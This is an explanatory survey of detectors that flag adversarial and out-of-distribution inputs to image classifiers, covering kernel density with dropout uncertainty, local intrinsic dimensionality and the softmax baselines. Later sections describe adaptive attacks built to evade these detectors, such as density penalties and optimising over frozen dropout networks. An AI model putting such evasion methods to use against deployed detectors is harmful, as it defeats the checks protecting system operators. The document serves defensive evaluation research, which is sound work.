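# Detectors meant to flag both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

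## What the two kinds of abnormal input are and how a detector is scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It returns a label even when nothing on the list fits the input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or class than the training data. From 2017 on, researchers proposed detectors that use a trained classifier's internal activations to flag inputs that look unlike the training data. They used or later tested these detectors on both kinds of abnormal input.

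Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" after finding that they could alter a network's prediction almost at will with changes too small to notice. In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees the same panda in both. An attacker looks for an altered input x′ = x + δ that changes the label while keeping the size of δ below a small limit ε.

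A picture of a house number is an OOD input for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, because none of those classes is correct. Many of the experiments on these detectors use pictures from the Street View House Numbers collection (SVHN). *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) separates near-OOD inputs, which mainly show new classes, from far-OOD inputs, which also differ in general appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes, are near-OOD and house numbers are far-OOD.

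*Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), describes OOD inputs as images whose content differs from the training data, and adversarial examples as images whose pixels have been altered without changing the content. Researchers dispute whether a familiar image that has been attacked should also count as OOD.

### Why softmax confidence can be high on both

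A classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, by p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and people read the largest of these as the classifier's confidence. The result depends only on the differences between logits, so with two classes, logits of 8 and 3 give the first class 99.3%, and so do logits of −20 and −25. A house number may therefore match every class poorly and still get near-certain confidence, because it matches one class a little less poorly than the others.

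The last layer makes this worse because it computes each logit as a linear function of the feature vector. The gap between two logits therefore keeps growing as the features move away from the boundary between the two classes, whether or not any training images lie there. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) wrote that they abandoned softmax confidence because it can be high for abnormal inputs that lie far from the decision boundary.

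An attacked image gets its high confidence more directly, since raising the wrong class's score is how the attacker changes the label. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes suffice. Suppose that a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn. The change to any one pixel stays at ε, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. (The budget was generous, a quarter of the full range from black to white, though people could still read the digits.)

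### The off-manifold hypothesis

Softmax confidence doesn't indicate where the training data lie, so the obvious remedy is to measure that. Photographs of real things fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and many researchers assume that this part is a manifold, a curved surface of low dimension. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that moving along this surface changes what an image shows, so a perturbation that leaves the content unchanged must push the image off the surface. The idea that adversarial examples lie away from the region that natural data occupy is called the off-manifold hypothesis. Detectors usually look for this displacement in feature space, the space of activation vectors that a layer of the network computes from its inputs, because the regions belonging to different classes should have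 simpler shapes there than in pixel space.

OOD inputs lie away from the training data more or less by definition. If adversarial examples do too, one measure of distance from the training data would catch both. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that one mechanism also takes fewer resources to run and maintain than two. In 2018, Lee and colleagues wrote that most earlier work had not evaluated detection of both kinds of input, and that they knew of no detector that did well on both.

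Feinman and colleagues presented the hypothesis as an assumption, and others had already proposed different explanations. Szegedy's group had suggested that low-probability "pockets" are densely scattered through the space of images. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed that the decision boundary lies close to the training data, tilted against it. If they are right, an attack can change an image's label without moving the image far, which leaves a detector little distance to measure. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that an attacked image could end up just beside the region of the class it is mistaken for, where a density estimate might miss it.

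### The attacks

Attacks differ in how they measure the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three usual measures: L0 is the number of altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Attacks also differ in how far past the decision boundary they move the image, which matters a good deal for detection.

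The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, computes how the training loss J changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, all in one step: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J). Some papers use the broader name FGM, which also covers versions that scale the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin et al., 2016), repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result to stay within ε of the original. An attacker can stop BIM at the first step that changes the label (BIM-a), which leaves the image barely across the boundary, or let it run on (BIM-b), which moves the image deep into the wrong class. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes a closely related method, projected gradient descent (PGD),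 as a multi-step FGSM that projects each result back into the allowed ball around the original. Attackers commonly start PGD from a random point in that ball.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps the number of altered pixels small. It changes the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool keeps the L2 change small. It treats the classifier as linear, calculates the shortest step to a class boundary, and takes that step, repeating the process because the real classifier is curved. It therefore tends to stop just past the boundary.

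The L2 form of Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where c balances a small change against success. The second term is f(x′) = max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ), where Z_t is the logit of the target class and Z_other is the largest logit among the remaining classes. This term stops falling once the target leads by κ, for example by 20 when κ = 20. With κ = 0, the search settles at the decision boundary. The parameter κ is called the attack confidence, and an attacker can raise it by accepting a larger change. The elastic-net attack adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute changes, to the same kind of objective, which tends to concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

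### Baselines, AUROC and false alarms

A detector gives each input a score, and the user sets a threshold beyond which the score triggers an alarm. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A low MSP suggests that the input is abnormal. ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, refines this method by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. It also nudges each input to raise the softmax score of the predicted class, which tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for OOD ones. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on examples of OOD inputs, but Lee and colleagues objected that users often have no such examples beforehand.

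AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random abnormal input as more abnormal than a random normal one. For example, if three normal images score 1, 2 and 3 and two abnormal images score 2.5 and 4, there are six pairs of one normal and one abnormal image. The abnormal image scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% on average. A value below 50% means that the detector usually ranks normal inputs as more abnormal than abnormal ones.

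AUROC needs no threshold, so it is easy to compare across detectors, but it is also easy to read too much into a high score. The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of abnormal inputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Many papers call this "TNR at 95% TPR" because they treat normal inputs as the positives. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detectors. With a ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD inputs, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.9% for MSP and 96.7% for ODIN, a gap of about seven points. At 5% false alarms, MSP caught 32.5% of the house numbers and ODIN caught 86.6%.

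The threshold also has to come from images not used to fit the detector. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) found that one detector seemed to withstand an attack only because he had set its threshold on the fitting data. Its false-alarm rate was 5% on that data but 77% on new images.

Even if the false-alarm rate is truly 5%, that is high when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, 1,000 of them attacks, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks and flags 5% of the 999,000 normal inputs. It raises 900 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so under 2% of all alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

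These measures show how differently confidence behaves on the two kinds of input. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) scored 14 CIFAR-10 models, with three runs of each. They compared MSP with the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training classes in feature space, and attacked the models with PGD at three L∞ budgets.

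| AUROC (%) | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.0 | 85.3 | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Mahalanobis score | 88.9 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 87.5 |

At the largest attack budget, the softmax baseline ranks the clean image as more suspicious than the adversarial one in nearly 98 of 100 pairs. A larger budget lets the attacker make the classifier more confident in the wrong class, but it also moves the image farther from the training data. On out-of-distribution images, though, the distance score only ties with softmax on house numbers and does worse on CIFAR-100. Borji's results on a single ResNet-18 were more favourable to the distance score. At a 5% false-alarm rate, maximum softmax probability (MSP) flagged 53% of house numbers and none of the PGD images, while the Mahalanobis score flagged 70% and 98%.

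### What the attacker takes into account

All the PGD images in these comparisons came from oblivious attacks, which target the classifier without accounting for the detector. These attacks are the easiest for a detector to catch, and most of the impressive results in this literature come from them.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on one network and uses it against another. This works because networks with different layers or training data often misclassify the same altered images, as Szegedy and colleagues found. An attacker who can only send queries to a system can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting images against the system. A higher attack confidence makes transfer more likely. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence examples from an ordinary network to fool one that had defensive distillation, a retraining method then thought to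 block attacks.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, usually by adding the detector's score to the quantity being minimised. The attack's success must therefore be measured on both goals. Kalita and Singh tested their own detector, which checks whether a prediction stays the same under mild changes such as blur or a small rotation. Against plain PGD at a budget of 4/255, the detector reached an AUROC of 81%, and 98% of the attacks changed the label. When the attacker put a heavy penalty on unstable predictions, the AUROC fell to 9%, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the label. A lighter penalty worked better for the attacker, with 70% of labels changed and an AUROC of 67%. Kalita and Singh did not try a stronger adaptive objective or claim robustness.

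An attacker can also target the OOD detector by slightly altering a familiar image until the detector rejects it, or an unfamiliar one until the detector accepts it. Karunanayake and colleagues call resistance to these attacks robust OOD detection. They use the term unified robustness for a single approach that handles both unaltered OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier.

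## Kernel density with dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues built one of the first detectors based on the off-manifold hypothesis. Their detector gives an image two scores. One measures how close the image's features lie to those of training images with the same label, and the other measures how much the classifier's output varies when dropout randomly disables units in the network. A small regression model turns the two scores into a probability that the image is adversarial. Later papers call it KD+BU, short for kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

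The reason for having two scores lies in where an adversarial image can end up. Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "cat", and the altered picture lies off the surface that natural images occupy. Feinman and colleagues distinguished three positions for it:

- far from the region of the cat pictures;
- close to the cat region but far from the boundary between "cat" and "dog", for example in a dent, or "pocket", in the cat region;
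- close to both the cat region and the boundary.

Kernel density should expose an image that is far from known cats, but it may miss one that is close to them. If the image is near the decision boundary, dropout gives a second sign, because a small change to the network can change the decision. An image in a pocket shows neither sign clearly, and Feinman et al. expected it to be very hard to detect.

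### Density in the last hidden layer

Kernel density estimation places a bump of fixed width on every training point and averages the heights of all the bumps at the location of interest. Feinman and colleagues did this in the last hidden layer. Write φ(x) for the activations of that layer, t for the label that the classifier gives to x, and X_t for the training images of class t. The density score is

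D(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²), summed over the images x_i in X_t.

The sum includes only training images of the predicted class, so an adversarial image of a dog that the classifier labels "cat" is compared only with images of cats.

In an example with σ = 1 and a last hidden layer of two units, three training images of cats have the features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new cat image at (0.5, 0.5) lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from each of them, so every term is exp(−0.5) and the density, which is the average of the terms, is 0.61. An attacked image of a dog, which the network labels "cat", lies at (2, 1). Its squared distances are 5, 2 and 4, so the terms are 0.007, 0.135 and 0.018, and the density is 0.053. The detector uses the logarithm of the density, which is −0.5 for the cat and −2.9 for the dog.

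The terms shrink so quickly with distance that the nearest cat supplies most of the dog's density. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly they shrink. If it is too small, the estimate becomes a set of spikes, and ordinary images that fall between them look abnormal too. A bandwidth that is too large smooths over the gaps between real clusters. The paper's code, *detecting adversarial samples*, sets the bandwidth to 1.20 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for SVHN, with a warning to retune it if the network changes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, retuned it for their own classifiers and chose 3.79 for MNIST, about three times the original value.

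Feinman and colleagues also followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of a BIM attack. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. After the label changes, the detector uses only the density under the wrong class, so it depends on the attacked image approaching that class without reaching it.

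### Variance over 50 dropout passes

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units, often half, at each training step. Normally all the units are active after training. Gal and Ghahramani had shown that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which represents many functions that fit the training data rather than just one. If dropout is left on, running the same image through the network repeatedly amounts to sampling from those functions. The samples should agree where the training data determine the answer.

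Feinman and colleagues made T = 50 passes per image. If ŷ_i is the vector of class probabilities from pass i and ȳ is the average of these vectors, the uncertainty score is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷ_iᵀŷ_i − ȳᵀȳ,

which is the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. (The released code averages over the classes instead, which divides every score by the same number and doesn't change the ranking.)

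Suppose there are two classes and four passes, and a clean image of a cat gets "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98. The variance is 0.00005 for each class, so U = 0.0001. An attacked image of a dog near the boundary might get 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.05 for each class, so U = 0.1, a thousand times as high.

The variance was a rather ad hoc choice, but Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, later suggested why it might be sensible. They compared it with the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The mutual information is high when the passes confidently contradict one another and low when every pass is equally undecided, as with a handwritten digit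 halfway between a 1 and a 7. The leading term of its series expansion is the variance, up to a constant factor, so the variance should respond mainly to disagreement between the passes and much less to ambiguity in the image.

### The logistic regression and its results

The detector standardises both scores, so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and feeds them to a logistic regression:

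p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·u + c·d))),

where u is the standardised uncertainty, d is the standardised log density, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to labelled examples. Suppose that fitting gives a = −1, b = 1 and c = −2. A clean image with u = −0.5 and d = 0.5 gets p = 8%, and an attacked image with u = 2 and d = −1.5 gets 98%.

Feinman and colleagues trained a classifier on each of three datasets and attacked only the test images that it had labelled correctly. They also made a noisy copy of each image, with random changes matched in size to the attack, and counted these copies as normal, since a detector that reacts to any change in the pixels would be of little use. Across all attacks, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN. Results for single attacks on CIFAR-10 varied widely. In the table below, the two middle columns give the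 share of attacked images whose score moved in the expected direction relative to the original image's score.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Uncertainty rose (%) | Density fell (%) | AUROC, both scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7 | 70.1 | 72.23 |
| BIM-a (stops at the boundary) | 83.4 | 76.4 | 81.05 |
| BIM-b (runs past the boundary) | 4.0 | 98.8 | 95.41 |
| JSMA | 93.5 | 91.5 | 91.52 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 form | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.17 |

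BIM-b shows why one score wasn't enough, because it raised the uncertainty of only 4.0% of the images but lowered the density of 98.8%. Ma and colleagues attributed the low uncertainty to BIM-b pushing an image so far beyond the boundary that the network can lose half its units and still give the same wrong answer. If a class has an average probability of q over the passes, its variance also can't exceed q(1 − q), so the passes can't disagree much when the average is close to 0 or 1. Four passes of 0.99, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00 give U = 0.00005, half the value of the clean cat above. In the invented regression, an image with the same uncertainty as the clean one (u = −0.5) but a density of d = −2 still gets p = 92%, entirely because of its density.

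Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison, fitting a regression for each attack and testing it on held-out images. On MNIST, density and uncertainty complemented each other. Uncertainty alone fell below chance on the fast gradient attack (32.37%) and on BIM-b (25.46%), where density reached 78.12% and 98.61%. Density was weaker on JSMA, at 68.77% against 88.74% for uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the combination never beat the better single score by more than 2.4 points, and it was slightly worse on two of the five attacks. Local intrinsic dimensionality, their own measure, scored higher than all of these on every attack and dataset. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), an experimental comparison of detectors, likewise found KD+BU more effective against BIM and PGD than against other attacks.

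All of these AUROCs are for seen attacks, because Feinman and colleagues fitted their regression on images made with the same attacks that they then tested. They had criticised an earlier detector, by Metzen and colleagues, for needing generated attacks as training data, because nobody knows how much of the range of possible attacks such examples cover. Their own two scores need no attack examples, but fitting the weights that combine them does. These weights can greatly affect detection. When Ma and colleagues fitted a regression on uncertainty alone, it detected BIM-b with an AUROC of 97.32% after training on BIM-b and 2.65% after training on the fast gradient attack. Evidently the regression treated low uncertainty as the sign of an attack in one case and high uncertainty in the other.

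The released script is less strict than the procedure in the paper because it fits the regression on test images and then scores those same images. This is a smaller advantage than knowing the attack in advance, and it probably inflates the result only a little because the regression fits just three parameters to thousands of images.

### Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the two scores

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the density score and the dropout score. They treated the two as separate detectors and did not attack the regression that combines them. They began with an oblivious attack, then used an adaptive attack in which the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and then an attack in which the attacker knew the method but not the trained model.

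Against the oblivious attack, the density score worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the original for 80% of images. This contradicts the table above, where the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the density of 92.4% of images. Feinman and colleagues had used the L0 form of the attack, which changed their CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 length of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 form, which needed a change of only about 0.17 against an unprotected CIFAR-10 network and so left less displacement to detect. The classifiers also differed, which may matter just as much. When Ma and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's own attack code against a 12-layer network like the original one, density still reached an AUROC of 91.35%.

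To evade the density score on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added it to the quantity that their attack minimises:

‖x′ − x‖² + c·(f(x′) + max(−log D(x′) − ε, 0)).

Here f is the term from their ordinary attack that pushes the image into the target class. They set ε to the median of −log D over the training set, so the new penalty disappears once the attacked image has a higher density than half the training images. The search first finds an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually catches, and then starts from that image and lowers the penalty. They described the attack as effective without giving a success rate. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice something wrong with the digit. An attacker who had only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with the same amount of change.

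Dropout uncertainty was harder to evade. Under the oblivious attack, it caught 75% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. For their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner gave the classifier an extra "adversarial" class, whose logit was the largest whenever U exceeded the detector's threshold, and then searched for images that avoided this class. The detector still caught 60% of them because U depends on softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c kept the terms of the objective in balance.

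They then dropped U from the objective, drew n random dropout patterns, froze each as an ordinary network, and minimised the sum f_1(x′) + … + f_n(x′), where f_j is the usual misclassification term computed on network j. If all the networks assign the target label, a network with a new dropout pattern will very probably assign it too, so the variance stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST it needed an average change of 3.68, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10 it needed 1.1, about five times as much as without the detector, though people still couldn't see the difference.

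Carlini and Wagner called dropout randomisation by far the most effective of the ten defences and the only one that they had not completely broken. They reasoned that an image that must fool many random versions of a network is nearly as hard to make as one that must transfer to a network the attacker has never seen, so knowing the model's parameters no longer helps much. Their MNIST images fooled a second network, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time once they raised the average change to 4.23. The fivefold increase in the necessary change on CIFAR-10 was also much larger than the increases from two detectors that rely on a second neural network, which were under 5% and 34%. The ranking on MNIST is less clear, because they described 3.68 as the largest change that any defence required but reported 3.81 for the density score.

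### Attacks that run past the boundary

The 95% detection rate on CIFAR-10 came from an attack that looks for the closest adversarial example, which lies just past the decision boundary. Dropout disagreement is greatest there and falls farther in, as BIM-b had already shown. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found the same with PGD. It mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. On this measure, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejected every clean image first 12.5%. A dropout network on CIFAR-10 scored 77.0% for FGSM but only 22.9% for PGD.

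Although this PGD attack was oblivious, the model was less uncertain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. A version that then lowered the uncertainty directly reduced the figure to 19.7%. Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction, which also includes ambiguity, so their numbers don't transfer exactly to the variance score. However, they reported finding no advantage in isolating the part that reflects disagreement.

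Feng and colleagues also re-examined the main experiment by Smith and Gal, who had reported an AUROC of about 73% for mutual information against BIM on photographs of cats and dogs. After they corrected several errors in the code, including wrongly cropped noisy images and a softmax applied twice, uncertainty did no better than chance. The derivation that links variance to mutual information doesn't depend on that experiment. It also shows that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so any attack that makes the network confident also forces the mutual information down, and the corrected results support this.

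### Advice on evaluating detectors

Carlini and Wagner made several recommendations based on the failures they had seen, including testing detectors against strong iterative attacks. The detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images on CIFAR-10, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from the L2 attack and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images. They also asked researchers to show that their own detectors withstand strong adaptive attacks.

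They warned against relying on MNIST alone. One of the ten detectors worked there because the border pixels of the digits are almost always exactly zero and typical attacks change them, which isn't true of CIFAR-10. They wanted researchers to report detection and false-alarm rates together, or at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and to publish their code, which was missing for seven of the ten detectors. Feinman and colleagues had done well on some of these points. They had used three datasets, plotted the trade-off between detections and false alarms, and published their code, but they had not tried an adaptive attack.

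### Out-of-distribution inputs

Feinman and colleagues did not test OOD inputs. They used images of house numbers only to train and test a separate classifier. Apart from the adversarial images, the only unusual inputs were the noisy copies, which the detector was supposed to accept. Both scores could in principle respond to an unfamiliar image, and other researchers have since built OOD detectors on kernel density.

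Later work on dropout uncertainty has had mixed results. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder, a network that can generate images from points in a low-dimensional space, to map how an MNIST classifier behaves away from its training data. The uncertainty was reasonable close to the digits, but farther out it had "holes" where the classifier was confident about images that were essentially nonsense, including one it classified as a 2. They attributed the holes to dropout exploring only networks close to a single solution, while the training data allow many others. Pooling the predictions of several separately trained dropout networks closed some of the holes.

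Feng and colleagues also mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with an equal number of unaltered photographs of house numbers, and again rejected the most uncertain images first. The dropout network scored 77.5% on their measure, not far below the maximum of 87.5%. They then used PGD to alter the house numbers so that the network would be less uncertain about them. The score fell to 15.3%, meaning the network rejected nearly all of the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

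## Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density depends on how close an image's neighbours are. Ma and colleagues instead proposed measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a quantity defined by co-author Michael Houle. They illustrated the difference with a normal point and an adversarial one. Density measures could not distinguish the two, since each had 50 neighbours nearby, the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

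### From the volume of a ball to an estimate

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions, volume grows in proportion to r^m, so anyone who knows the volumes V_1 and V_2 at two radii can work out the dimension:

m = ln(V_2/V_1) / ln(r_2/r_1).

For the disc, this gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

A set of data points has no volume, so Houle replaced it with F(r), the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x. As the two radii move together, the formula becomes r·F′(r)/F(r). The LID of x is the limit of this expression as the radius shrinks to zero:

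LID(x) = lim r·F′(r)/F(r), as r → 0.

If the data fill an m-dimensional surface evenly around x, then F(r) = c·r^m for some constant c, and the expression equals m at every small radius. Real data are less regular, so the result is rarely a whole number and only roughly indicates how many dimensions the data occupy around x.

In practice nobody knows F, and the detector has to estimate LID from a sample. Amsaleg and colleagues had derived several estimators from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually small or large values. Ma and colleagues chose the maximum-likelihood estimator. If r_1, …, r_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

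LID(x) ≈ −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_k)].

If a point has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing by the largest distance gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whose logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, so the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms are −0.288, −0.134, −0.051 and 0, the average is −0.118, and the estimate is about 8.5.

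The second estimate is higher because the neighbours are bunched near the largest distance. This is typical in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Multiplying all four distances by ten would change neither estimate, because each depends only on the ratios between the distances. A point can therefore be far from all its neighbours and still have a low LID.

### Why an attacked image might score high

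Ma and colleagues started from the off-manifold hypothesis. The LID of a clean image is the fairly low dimension of the surface it lies on, but an attacker can usually change every pixel and so move the image along all the dimensions of the space. The researchers expected an altered image to have neighbours from more than one surface, because an image whose neighbours nearly all came from its original surface would probably not be adversarial. Together, these neighbours should span more dimensions than any single surface.

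The estimator also responds to the displacement itself. Suppose an image lies on a flat surface with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack moves it 3 units straight off that surface. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to 4.2. If the attack moves the image 6 units, the estimate reaches 10.7. The estimate rises because the image's nearest points are now almost equally far away, even though the surface has the same number of dimensions as before.

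Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, objected that earlier work had given only an intuition for this effect. They derived lower and upper bounds on the LID of a perturbed point and showed that the bounds, especially the lower one, tend to rise with the size of the perturbation. This supports using LID to detect large perturbations, but attackers try to keep theirs small.

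The size of the change in pixels was a poor predictor of how well LID detected an attack. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed images by an average L2 length of 0.37, the least of the five attacks, and LID detected it with an AUROC of 98.94%. The fast gradient attack changed them by 2.74, but the AUROC was only 82.38%. Detection evidently depends more on where an image ends up in feature space than on how far it moves in pixel space.

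Ma and colleagues also cited a theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues about how easily a perturbation can change which points are nearest neighbours. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) refines a later version of that result. The relative size of the perturbation needed shrinks, on average, as LID grows. This implies that points with a high LID are easy to attack, but a detector needs attacked points to have a high LID, which doesn't follow from the result.

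### One estimate per layer

The detector estimates LID separately in each layer of the classifier, using the Euclidean distance between activation vectors. Searching the whole training set for neighbours would be slow, so Ma and colleagues drew random minibatches of 100 normal images and searched only those. They set k to 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 30 for SVHN.

To train the detector, they made two copies of each minibatch, attacking the images in one and adding random noise of matching size to those in the other, as Feinman and colleagues had done. They then estimated the LID of every image at each layer from its neighbours in the normal minibatch. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers by their count, including the input and the softmax output, so each image had 26 LID estimates. They trained a logistic regression on these estimates to separate attacked images from normal and noisy ones.

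A neighbourhood of 20 images out of 100 is hardly local, and the estimates are noisy. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, pointed out that the estimator's variance is the squared true dimension divided by the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about 22% of the true dimension, so the error grows with LID. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the estimator is unstable on small samples, but argued that the regression more than makes up for it. Minibatches of 1,000 images did improve their best results.

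Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the LID detector reached an AUROC of 98.94%, compared with 93.77% for KD+BU. The gap was similar on MNIST (99.24% and 95.35%) and SVHN (97.60% and 90.66%). On CIFAR-10, the advantage nearly disappeared for BIM-a, the version of BIM that stops at the decision boundary, where LID reached 82.51% and KD+BU 81.33%. Detectors fitted only on fast gradient images also did well against the other attacks. Ma and colleagues did not test OOD inputs, but Lee and colleagues later did.

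On CIFAR-10, LID separated Carlini-Wagner images from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and most clearly at the softmax output. It didn't reveal adversarial regions in the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, though such regions may exist in every layer, as Ma and colleagues supposed.

### Ma and colleagues' adaptive test

Ma and colleagues wrote that their main goal was to characterise the regions where adversarial examples lie, and that a pure defence would require stronger assumptions about the attacker. They ran the attacks with default settings and left variations in settings such as attack confidence for future work. Even so, they tested whether an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it.

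They followed the approach that Carlini and Wagner had used against kernel density, adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's objective:

‖x′ − x‖² + α·(ℓ(x′) + ℓ_LID(x′)).

Here ℓ is the term that makes the classifier give the wrong label, ℓ_LID rewards a low LID in the layer just before the softmax, and α balances the two against the size of the change. For each attack, a search between 0.001 and 1,000,000 selected the best α.

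On 1,000 images per dataset, the attack never got past the full detector. Ma and colleagues then made the attacker's task easier by having the detector use only the layer that the penalty targeted. The attack still failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. They concluded that adding LID to the attack's objective did not make detection harder, whereas Carlini and Wagner had found that adding kernel density did.

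### Why the attack had failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the same conference, including the LID detector, and found that seven appeared robust only because they obscured the gradients that attacks relied on. They included LID because the adaptive test suggested that it was hard to evade, even though its authors had told them it was not intended as a defence.

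They took the high failure rate as a warning sign that the attack's search had got stuck. Ma and colleagues' attack had no fixed limit on how far it could change an image, so it should have succeeded every time. An attacker with that much freedom could turn a photograph of a dog into a real photograph of a cat, which a detector ought to accept.

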